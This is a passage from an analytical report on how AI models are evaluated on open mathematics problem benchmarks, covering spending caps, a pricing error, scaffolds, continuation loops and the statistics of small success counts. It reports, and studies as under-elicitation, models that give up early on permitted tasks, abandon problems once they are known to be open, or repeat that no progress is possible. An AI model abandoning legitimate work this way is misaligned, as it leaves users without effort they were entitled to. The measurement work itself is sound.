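Adamczewski ran OEIS Open at two budgets. Three models attempted all 492 conjectures once, at up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The second budget was $200 per conjecture. The full list could have cost $98,400 per model at that limit, so he used the random subset of 100, where the maximum was $20,000. Claude Fable 5 did best on the subset, solving 44%.

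A single run at a high budget also provides estimates for lower ones. Adamczewski recorded how much each attempt had cost at the moment it succeeded. The share of conjectures solved for $50 or less in a $200 run estimates what the model would have scored with a $50 cap. He found that scores rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If *S* is the score in per cent and *B* is the budget in dollars, then

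*S*(*B*) ≈ *a* + 10 · log₁₀(*B*),

where *a* depends on the model and the problems. For Opus 4.8 on the full list, a score of 30% at $50 gives *a* ≈ 13.

| Budget per conjecture | Score from the formula |
|---|---|
| $25 | 27% |
| $50 | 30% (measured) |
| $100 | 33% |
| $200 | 36% |
| $500 | 40% |

Doubling the budget adds 10 · log₁₀(2), or about three points. A three-point lead on this benchmark is therefore about as much as another model could gain from twice the budget. By the same formula, GPT-5.5 would need about $125 per conjecture to match the 30% that Opus 4.8 scored at $50.

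The formula applies only to roughly the range of spending that Adamczewski tested. Extended beyond it, the formula would give Opus 4.8 a score of zero at five cents and more than 100% at a billion dollars. There is also no reason to expect the same ten points on a harder list. Even within the tested range, the curve is only approximate, because the scaffold shows agents their budget. An agent with $200 may explore longer before committing to an approach, so its first $50 of work may achieve less than a run limited to $50 from the start.

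Because each tenfold increase in budget brings a similar gain, each further solution costs more. Opus 4.8's successful runs cost $10 on average, but the evaluator also pays for failed runs. If all 345 failed runs used their full $50, the benchmark cost about $18,700, or $127 per solved conjecture. Raising the cap to $200 would cost up to another $52,000. The formula predicts about 30 more solutions at that cap, which would then cost up to about $1,700 each.

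### Why 30% and 44% are not comparable

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30% on OEIS Open and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 44%, but Fable 5 also had four times the budget and a different set of problems. The 14-point gap therefore doesn't show how much better the newer model is. Adamczewski's records contain enough detail to roughly separate the effects of the model, the budget and the problem set.

| Model | Problems | Budget | Score |
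|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 492 | $50 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Subset of 100 | $50 | At least 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Subset of 100 | $200 | 36–41%, depending on the agent |
| Claude Fable 5 | Subset of 100 | $200 | 44% |

The second row is based on the overlap between the two models' results. Opus 4.8, with $50, had solved 35 of the 44 conjectures that Fable 5 solved. All 35 are in the subset of 100, so Opus 4.8 scored at least 35% there. The subset was evidently somewhat easier for it than the full list of 492. This is not surprising, since a random subset of that size will typically differ from the full list by about four points.

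Changing the problems therefore accounts for at least five of the 14 points. The larger budget accounts for at most six, which agrees with the six points the formula gives for a fourfold increase. The newer model accounts for between three and eight. Adamczewski likewise puts the newest models' lead over the previous generation at only a few points, and does not consider it a qualitative jump.

The easier subset also affects his projection for the full list. He multiplies 44% by 492 and expects the best models to solve about 216 conjectures at $200 each. If the subset is five percentage points easier than the full list for Fable 5 too, the estimate falls to about 190.

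### FrontierMath Erdős at $300 a problem

The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are much harder than those in OEIS Open. Bloom chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. In Epoch AI's run, published on 1 September 2026, five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

| Model | Solved, of 68 | Score |
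|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% |

One of GPT-6 Astra's two solutions disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which concerns infinite graphs. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no two connected points match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very close to bipartite, however strictly "very close" was defined. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice under a strict enough definition. Its other solution was a proof for problem 126, about how many different primes divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set.

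Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Every attempt by the other four models ran out of budget, so their scores of zero apply only to a $300 budget and this scaffold. More money helped GPT-6 Astra, which solved three more conjectures in extra attempts outside the protocol, at a cost of at least $363 per solution.

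### How a pricing error changed the score from three to two

GPT-6 Astra originally solved three conjectures in the official run. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the scaffold calculated the model's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a calculated $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and accepted only solutions that cost $300 or less at the actual prices. The apparent costs in the next table assume that actual prices were 1.9 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, because 1.9 is the middle of the range they report.

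| Problem | Apparent cost | Actual cost | Budget the model saw remaining | Budget really remaining | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | $115 | $218 | $185 | $82 | Yes |
| 126 | $130 | $247 | $170 | $53 | Yes |
| 1 | $213 | $405 | $87 | None, $105 over | No |

Problem 1 asks how large the numbers in a set must be if all its subsets have different sums. Erdős posed a version of it in 1931, and GPT-6 Astra disproved his conjecture. The solution is as valid as the other two, but it was excluded because it cost too much. This lowered the score from 3 of 68 (4.4%) to 2 of 68 (2.9%).

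The failed attempts needed no correction, because an attempt that fails with $550 has also failed within its first $300. If the error had stopped attempts at $150 instead, nobody could have worked out what the next $150 would have produced. So when a price is uncertain, evaluators should err toward a higher limit and later discard any results beyond the intended one.

One remaining problem was that the model could check its budget with a tool that used the wrong prices. When the model had spent $300, the tool reported about $160 spent and $140 left. A model shown a large remaining budget may try a new approach or explore a side question. With an accurate figure, it might have concentrated on writing up its best argument in Lean, and some of the 65 failures might have become successes. The error could also have helped on problem 126, where the model finished with $53 left but the tool showed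 about $170. With the true figure, it might have rushed the proof or given up. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have behaved differently with accurate prices, but they judged the correction better than discarding the run.

Two evaluators who both spend $300 can get different results if only one of their scaffolds shows the model how much of the budget is left, so evaluators should publish what budget information the model could see.

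Prices also change after a run. If a vendor halves its prices, $300 buys twice as many tokens, which would raise a score on OEIS Open by about three points without any change in the model. Epoch AI uses each model's standard API prices, so a score under a spending cap depends on prices at the time of the run.

### Equal tokens, money, time or maximum settings

Evaluators who want to treat two models equally have to decide whether to give them equal tokens, time or money. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Model A costs $50 per million output tokens and writes 50 tokens a second. Model B costs $10 per million and writes 100 a second. With six million tokens per problem, A solves 30% of the problems and B solves 26%. Both gain ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and input costs are negligible.

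| What is equal | A's tokens | B's tokens | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens: 6 million each | 6 million | 6 million | 30% | 26% |
| Money: $300 each | 6 million | 30 million | 30% | 33% |
| Time: 24 hours each | 4.3 million | 8.6 million | 29% | 28% |
| Nothing: each at its maximum | 20 million | 30 million | 35% | 33% |

B leads only when the money is equal. The scores under the other three rules are just as accurate, but they answer different questions.

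Giving every model the same number of tokens favours large, expensive models, because each of their tokens takes more computing to produce. An equal token limit suits a researcher who wants to know which model makes better use of a given amount of reasoning. The comparison is only approximate, because companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same proof may take more tokens in one model than in another.

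Giving each model the same budget in dollars shows what a mathematician with $300 can expect. It also accounts for the different prices of input and output tokens, which a simple token count does not. But it favours cheap models, including any that a vendor sells below cost to win customers.

Giving every system the same amount of time favours models that generate text quickly and systems that divide the work among many subagents running in parallel. This comparison suits someone with a deadline. But the results are hard to reproduce, because a vendor's servers may be faster on one day than another. Evaluators should also state whether time spent waiting for an overloaded server counts towards the limit.

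Maximum settings favour the model whose vendor allows it to reason longest. They are better for estimating the most a model can do than for ranking models, since one model may lead because it was allowed to reason longer.

Because of a pricing error, the scaffold charged both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at Sol's prices, which gave them about the same token allowance. Astra solved three conjectures under this limit and Sol solved none. At equal money, Astra had roughly half as many tokens as Sol and still solved two. Astra led whether the limit was set in tokens or money, but with so few solutions it is hard to say by how much.

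A spending cap is a reasonable default for a benchmark that many people will read for different purposes, provided the evaluator also publishes the tokens, time and cost of every attempt. Readers can then apply a lower cap or different prices. Adamczewski and Bloom could correct their score only because they had kept the token counts.

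## Choosing the scaffold, tools and instructions

A larger budget does not help a model that stops early. In the closed-book runs of OpenFrontiers, GPT-6.1-sol had three hours for each problem but typically used about three minutes. When the scaffold repeatedly prompted it to continue, it solved seven problems instead of two.

A failed run shows only that one configuration failed. Under-elicitation means that a test brings out less than the model can do, because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or a scaffold that lets the model give up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, but Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used the same model to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous question about networks. The two results don't conflict, because the problems were different and a company can choose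 which successes to announce. Still, the score of zero doesn't mean that the model can't solve famous open problems.

### Signs of under-elicitation

Evaluators can find many of these failures by reading the transcripts of unsuccessful runs. The examples in the table come from Yao and colleagues, except for the refusals, which Epoch AI saw in the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems.

| Sign | Example | What to try |
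|---|---|---|
| The model stops with most of its budget left | Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped within about 20 seconds | Resume the session |
| It gives up because the problem is open | GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think | Leave the problem's status out of the prompt |
| It ends without submitting anything | GPT-6-luna left no Lean file in any of 50 closed-book attempts | Resume, and point out that there is no submission |
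| Software errors end the run | 13 of 50 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B with frozen retrieval | Fix the fault and rerun |
| The reasoning exceeds a default length limit | GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B often needed more than 32,000 tokens | Raise the limit |

In the pilot, Epoch AI typed the problems directly into the two models' web apps. It also gave them "warm-ups", variants of the problems with known solutions. The models could generally solve these, so they evidently understood the instructions and knew the subject. On the open versions, they sometimes kept trying numerical optimisation when the problem probably needed a new concept, and at other times they would "recognize the problem as open and simply give up". An evaluator can see from the transcript whether a model tried a dozen constructions or just wrote a paragraph about how hard the problem is. The evaluator learns little from the second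 kind of response about how difficult the problem is for that model.

Yao and colleagues give each problem a neutral identifier and delete any line that reveals whether anyone has solved it, but a model may still recognise a famous conjecture from its statement.

An evaluator who changes the prompt or tools in response to these signs should test the changes on separate practice problems. Otherwise, part of the chosen configuration's score will be due to luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each solves 20% of problems on average. On 100 practice problems, their scores will vary by about four percentage points by chance, and the best of the ten will score about 26%. On new problems, that prompt will average 20% again. If the evaluator picked the prompt using the test itself, the published score would be about 26%.

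The best problems to tune on are those that people solved after the model's knowledge cutoff, as in trials of effort levels. Warm-ups are easier to obtain, but they would not have revealed the main fault in the pilot, because the models gave up only on the real problems. Tuning can stop once several further changes bring no gain larger than chance would produce. The evaluator should then freeze the configuration and report how many others they tried.

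### The OpenFrontiers continuation experiment

Yao and colleagues ran all seven agents under two protocols. Under the native protocol, a session ended when the agent stopped. Under the continuation protocol, the scaffold resumed the session whenever the agent stopped with at least a minute left and no submission that passed a preliminary check. Each time, it sent a message with the remaining time, the state of the submission and some concrete work to try with the tools. The table gives the closed-book results, with median times over all 50 problems and solution counts out of the 40 solved ones.

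| Model | Minutes used, native | Minutes used, continuation | Solved, native | Solved, continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 | 180 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 | 180 | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.3 | 179 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2 | 179 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 | 180 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

The three models that stopped earliest gained the most, and the four open-weight models changed by at most two problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from joint last to second. An evaluator who used only the native protocol would have concluded that it was weaker than three of the open-weight models.

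GLM-5.3 fell from two solved problems to zero, though extra time is unlikely to have made it worse. Each agent had only one attempt per problem under each protocol, so a change of two problems can easily be chance, and GPT-6-luna's gain is no larger than that. GPT-6.1-sol's gain is harder to attribute to chance, because the seven agents solved only eight different problems in all the runs without the live web, and GPT-6.1-sol solved seven of them in this one run.

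Some of GPT-6.1-sol's gain may reflect earlier exposure. On the clean subset, which excludes problems solved by OpenAI's models or before the cutoff, its score rose from two to four out of 15. Sonnet's score rose from zero to three out of 30, so most of Sonnet's improvement remains.

The experiment shows that the continuation protocol as a whole helped, but it does not separate the effect of the extra working time from that of the advice. Restarting might have worked as well as resuming, since three hours is enough for nearly 60 three-minute attempts, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

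Continuation also makes leaks more damaging. With live web access, continuation raised Sonnet's successes from 6 to 24 of the 40 problems and GPT-6.1-sol's from 15 to 27. In nearly all the live-web successes, the agent had fetched a published solution. An evaluator who adds a continuation loop without blocking retrieval could mistake more persistent searching for better mathematical ability.

### Whether persistence belongs to the model or the scaffold

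Sonnet and the four open-weight models all ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, but their median times under the native protocol ranged from about 20 seconds to the full three hours. Because the scaffold was the same, the difference must come mostly from the models and their default reasoning settings. In that sense, stopping early is a trait of the model, and a user who asks one question and reads the reply will encounter it.

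A model may give up on a problem it is able to solve. With a simple loop, GPT-6.1-sol worked for three hours and solved problems it had abandoned. If a test is meant to show what a determined user could get from the model, leaving out such a loop makes the result misleading.

The loop worked much less well on Sonnet. The scaffold ended 41 of Sonnet's 50 closed-book attempts for stalling, defined as going 20 rounds in a row, or 30 out of 40, without using a tool. Yao and colleagues report that Sonnet kept repeating that no progress was possible. Its median time rose only to five minutes, so its four solutions probably still understate what it can do. A differently worded message or a higher effort level might get it to work longer.

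Instructions to persist are common in anecdotes about AI mathematics. According to Scientific American, telling the model not to give up was all it took to get the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. Epoch AI mentions a "whimsical" prompt for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, that tells the model to believe in itself. A single success can't show that such an instruction mattered, because nobody knows what the model would have done without it. The continuation experiment is better evidence because it includes that comparison, and it suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model.

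Evaluators should report results both with and without a continuation loop when their budget allows. If they publish only one score, readers need to know which it is. The agents in OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős keep working until they succeed or reach a limit, so scores on those benchmarks reflect a persistent scaffold.

### Plain and elaborate agents on OEIS Open

A more elaborate scaffold does not always help. The basic agent in OEIS Open is a loop in which the model writes reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. It has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining time and tokens. Adamczewski compared it with two variants on the random subset of 100 conjectures, at $200 per conjecture. One added the offline library of mathematics papers, and the other, DeepAgent, added subagents, memory and a to-do list.

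Neither variant made a clear difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 36% and 41% with every version of the agent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28% or 29%. With 100 conjectures, each score has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the comparison rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

The result may not apply to other problems. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence lists no links or references, so there may have been little for an agent to look up. The problems in FrontierMath Erdős have attracted far more papers, so a library could matter more there. Adamczewski and Bloom still include both additions in that benchmark's scaffold because future models may make better use of them.

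Adamczewski also compared the plain loop with AlphaProof Nexus, the system Tsoukalas and colleagues used to solve 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures. AlphaProof Nexus keeps a shared collection of unfinished Lean proofs, with "sorry" marking the gaps. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise these proofs and can call AlphaProof, a specialised proof-search program, to fill individual gaps. Copies of a smaller model rank the proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system returns more often to the higher-ranked ones. It stops when a proof has no gaps and passes the checker.

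| Scaffold | Main model | Model released | Solved, of 492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 9% |
| Plain loop | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 26% |
| Plain loop | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 30% |

On average, a solution cost about as much with AlphaProof Nexus as with the plain loop.

Adamczewski relates the result to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods eventually beat methods built around human ideas of how to solve a problem. He suggests that a few basic tools, with the model deciding when and how to apply them, may work better than a search procedure designed by people. The comparison fits that view but does not establish it, because the plain loop used newer models. Opus 4.8 came out three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and we don't know how well it would have done inside AlphaProof Nexus.

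Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the plain loop would help to separate the two effects. If it solved about 9%, the newer models would explain most of the gap, but if it solved about 25%, the elaborate search would seem to lower the score. Running it on the subset of 100 conjectures, at $50 each, would cost at most $5,000. Until someone does this, the results show only that a plain loop with a newer model can beat an elaborate system with an older one.

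### How the first problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems was solved

Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The scaffold provides Python, a command line and web search, and each run has a budget of a million output tokens. An accepted answer counts only after a mathematician has confirmed it. When Epoch AI launched the full benchmark in July 2026, it planned experiments with techniques from recent AI discoveries because its standard scaffold may not elicit a model's best performance.

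Outside users found the first solution before this scaffold was ready. The problem came from the mathematician Will Brian, who published it as a conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019 and had been unable to solve it since. A hypergraph is a set of points together with groups of those points, called edges. The problem is to find the most points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in at least one edge and, for any selection of edges, at most *n* points lie in exactly one of the selected edges.

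Brian and Larson had a construction with *k*ₙ points, where *k*₁ = 1 and

*k*ₙ = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + *k*_⌊*n*/2⌋ + *k*_⌊(*n*+1)/2⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. For *n* = 15 this gives 7 + 16 + 20 = 43 points. The task was to beat the formula by a constant factor, with the improvement already visible at *n* = 15.

Epoch AI recorded at the time that GPT-5.2 Pro had failed on this problem and even on its warm-up. In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from the newer GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. He had wondered whether the approach it used might work, "but it seemed hard to work out". Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports the results for six other models, each run four times on the problem in Epoch AI's new scaffold.

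| Model | Successful runs, of 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

A commenter on Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* suspected that the users had steered the model to the answer, and compared the model to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. The later runs are good evidence against that explanation, since three other models succeeded in a general-purpose scaffold. They also suggest that the improvement came from newer models, because the older ones failed in the same scaffold. Four runs are too few to be sure about any one model, though, since a model with a 25% chance of success per run would fail all four about a third of the time.

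The wording of the task may also have helped. Epoch AI's published prompt defines the problem, gives the known formula and continues, "Your task is to improve this lower bound by a constant factor". It does not mention that the problem is open or that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it, so it gives the model no obvious cue to give up. It contains no hint about the method, but it implies that an improvement exists. Brian had put the chance of that at 95–99%. A conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős reveals less, because the model has to work out whether to prove or disprove it.

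Passing the verifier required a program that produces large enough hypergraphs. GPT-5.4 Pro also wrote up its solution, but Epoch AI did not check whether the models in its scaffold could write a full proof of the general result. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. The episode is therefore better evidence about elicitation than about how AI would do on the harder problems in the list.

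In June, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, so readers can no longer check there whether a model tried hard or gave up. Transcripts of failed attempts are the most likely to reveal under-elicitation.

### One scaffold for every model, or each vendor's own

Adamczewski and Bloom test every model in the same published scaffold. Any difference in scores then comes from the models, from how well they suit that scaffold, or from chance. Other researchers can inspect the code and repeat the test.

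A shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. A vendor can train its model to work with its own tools, and the model may do worse with unfamiliar ones. If a model scores zero in the shared scaffold, the evaluator cannot tell from the score whether the mathematics or the software was the obstacle.

Running each model in its vendor's own scaffold gives it a better chance to perform at its best and is closer to what customers use. But the test then compares models and scaffolds together. In OpenFrontiers, the OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's Codex and Sonnet ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the difference between GPT-6.1-sol's seven solutions and Sonnet's four may be partly due to the scaffolds. Vendors also update their scaffolds, so an evaluator who doesn't record the version may be unable to repeat the result.

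Some models are tested without a scaffold from their own vendor. The four open-weight models in OpenFrontiers ran in Claude Code, a competitor's product. By default, Claude Code limits models it does not recognise to 32,000 output tokens, which would often have cut off GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Yao and colleagues noticed this and raised the limit to 128,000. An evaluator who missed it would have blamed the models for the effects of a Claude Code setting.

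A shared scaffold is better for ranking models, provided the evaluator checks every model's transcripts for signs that the scaffold doesn't suit that model. Estimating the most each model can do requires separate runs, which can use the vendor's scaffold or any other that works. Running a few models in both the shared scaffold and the vendor's on the same problems would show how much the choice matters.

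The separate runs are comparable only if every model gets a similar amount of tuning and money. Adamczewski and Bloom spent roughly $20,000 on GPT-6 Astra's official run and more than $220,000 on all its attempts, which raised its total from two solutions to five. They report no extra attempts for the other four models, whose totals of zero come from the official run alone.

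## Counting attempts and comparing small numbers of solutions

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős in its official run, and 5 counting all attempts. People and AI systems together had solved 17 by 29 October 2026. Only the official-run score of 2 can be compared with another model's score.

### Pass@1, pass@k and "ever solved"

The single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves on average when it gets one attempt at each. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. An "ever solved" count includes every problem that anyone has solved by any means, in any number of attempts, so it can only rise.

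To estimate pass@k for one problem, an evaluator makes *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only failures, so the formula gives the share of choices with at least one success. Averaging over all the problems gives the benchmark's pass@k.

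GPT-6 Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts. Three attempts make three possible pairs, and two of those pairs include the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 2/3. Counting pairs gives the correct value on average, whereas treating the observed rate of 1/3 as the true chance of success, which gives 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, is too low on average. For example, if the true chance is 1/3, pass@2 is 0.56. Over many sets of three attempts, counting pairs would average that value, while using the observed rate would average 0.48.

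The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to retries that build on earlier ones. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh et al., 2026) describes a public service that completes Lean proofs and restarts failed runs from their saved files and notes. Of 24 olympiad problems, it had proved 5 after the first recorded runs and 22 after restarts. Because these restarts continue earlier work, they are closer to a larger budget than to new attempts, and 22 of 24 is not a pass@k score.

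Repeated attempts are also useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. A Lean checker does this automatically. If the proofs are in ordinary prose, a referee may have to read all *k* of them.

### GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts

Besides the official run, Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and varying agent set-ups. The table combines these attempts with the official ones.

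| Problem | Solved | Cost of each solution | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Expected solutions | | | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5 |

If the other 63 conjectures contribute nothing, these totals correspond to 4.7%, 6.1% and 7.4% of the list. These figures are rough because the attempts varied in budget and set-up, and Epoch AI stresses that they are not a benchmark score. The pass@3 estimates of 1 for problems 548 and 571 are especially weak, because with only three attempts at each, a single success produces that estimate.

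The table also mixes the effects of extra attempts and extra money, but the costs help to separate them. All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four solutions to the other three problems cost more. If every attempt had stopped at $300, Astra would have solved only problems 74 and 126, no matter how many of these attempts counted, so the three additional conjectures came from larger budgets. The recorded costs also give a rough estimate of what one attempt per conjecture would achieve under other spending caps.

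| Cap per attempt | Expected solutions | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| $200 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| $300 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| $500 | 2.6 | 3.8% |
| $1,500 | 3.2 | 4.7% |

The values in the last two rows may be too low because some failed attempts may have stopped before reaching those caps. All the values depend on the assumption that the model would have worked the same way with a different budget.

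Astra's attempts outside the official run cost about $200,000, or about $67,000 for each of the three additional conjectures it solved. Much of the money went on conjectures that Astra never solved. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, and all 172 failed.

Those failures are stronger evidence about the group of conjectures than about any one of them. If Astra's average chance of success per attempt had been above about 1.7%, the probability of 172 failures in a row would have been below 5%. By the same standard, a single conjecture with three failed attempts could still have a success chance as high as 63% per attempt.

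### Repeated and distinct proofs

Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which suggests that it can do so reliably, although the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 61% to 100%. It solved problem 548 in one of three attempts, which gives an interval of 6% to 79%. Epoch AI suggests that if a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, the later model is presumably weaker at mathematics. A failure on problem 74 would be fair evidence of this, but a failure on problem 548 would be very little evidence, since Astra also failed there twice.

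It also matters whether the model finds the same proof each time. Adamczewski and Bloom judged, after a first look they call superficial, that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, though one cost more than three times as much as the other.

A model that reaches a result by several routes is probably not depending on one lucky idea or one half-remembered proof. It is also more likely to still succeed when the prompt or scaffold changes, because it can miss one route and find another. Success on problem 1 may depend on finding a single idea, which would fit the problem's lower success rate. Two solutions are too few to be sure, and the same pattern could arise if the problem has only one short solution.

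Correct solutions to the same problem can also differ in value. Problem 126 concerns a set of *n* whole numbers and the primes that divide at least one sum of two of them. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and the conjecture was that it grows faster. Astra's three arguments gave lower bounds that grow like *n*^(1/8), *n*^(1/3) and *n*^(1/2). Each bound proves the conjecture and would earn the same point, but the last is much stronger. So a mathematician may have reason to rerun a model on a problem it has already solved.

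### How repeated runs levelled off for GPT-5

The most detailed study of repeated runs on hard mathematics is Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025), which used problems with known answers. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers.

| Runs counted | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
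|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5 gained fewer points with each doubling of the number of runs, and Epoch AI estimated that its score would level off below 50%. Earlier work had suggested that each doubling adds about the same number of points, in which case enough runs would eventually solve every problem. To check the estimate, the researchers picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and tried each another 100 times, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

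We would expect a curve like this if the problems differ widely in difficulty. The first few runs solve the problems that the model gets right fairly often, and most of the remaining problems have a close to zero chance of being solved on any one attempt. More attempts could still solve some of them. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem that needs ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model's chance of solving it is about 1 in 1,000 per attempt, so it would need 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. A problem like that could easily remain unsolved after 132 attempts.

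Adding every other run that Epoch AI had on record, from several companies' models, raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. The researchers guessed that this share would stay below 70% even if all those runs were repeated endlessly. Some of the new solutions came from web search. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

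Faulty problems probably explain part of the plateau. The study allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, but Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 in these tiers after a review in 2026. However many attempts a model gets, it can match a wrong answer key only by making the same mistake.

The limit also applied only to the models of the time. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which the study had left out. A flattening pass@k curve shows that more runs of the same model will add little, but it doesn't show that later models can't solve the remaining problems.

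### Intervals for 2 of 68 and 0 of 68

Repeating a run shows how much luck affects the score on a fixed set of problems. The choice of problems is another source of error, so anyone who uses a score to predict how a model would do on other problems of the same kind has to allow for the small number on the list.

The Wilson interval is a good way to do this when successes are rare. For an observed share *p* of *n* problems, its ends are

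(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 of 68, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 10%. Astra's underlying success rate on such problems, in the official configuration, could be less than a third of its score or more than three times as high.

The more familiar method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −1% to 7%, which includes negative success rates that are impossible. Epoch AI publishes error bars of one standard error, which for Astra run from about 1% to 5%. Readers who mistake these for 95% intervals will think the score is much more precise than it is.

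For a model that solved nothing, the usual standard error is zero, as if the score were exact. It is better to ask how high the true success rate could be before a score of zero became surprising. If the rate is *r*, the chance of failing all 68 problems is (1 − *r*)⁶⁸, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 4.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of problems gives a quick approximation, here 4.4%. The four models that scored zero could therefore have a true rate of 3%, the same as Astra's score.

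### Comparing 2 solutions with 0

When two models attempt the same problems, only the problems that exactly one of them solved help to rank them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had two such problems, and Astra solved both. If the models were equally good, the same model would solve both half the time, so the exact paired test gives *p* = 0.5. The official scores alone are almost no evidence that Astra is better.

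| Problems solved by only one model | *p*-value if all favour the same model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 |

Even if every problem that only one of two models solves favours the same model, six such problems are needed to pass the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. If one model solves 3% of problems and its rival none, an evaluator would need about 200 problems to expect six such differences.

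The repeated attempts at problem 74 provide evidence missing from the official scores. Excluding its official success, Astra solved the problem in all five of its other attempts, each for less than $300. The other four models had one attempt each at up to $300, and all failed. If all nine attempts had the same chance of success, the probability that all five successes would be Astra's is 1 in 126. The agent set-up varied between Astra's attempts, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but luck is a poor explanation for the difference on this problem. It remains uncertain how far Astra's advantage extends to other problems, and more runs on problem 74 would not resolve that.

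### Related problems

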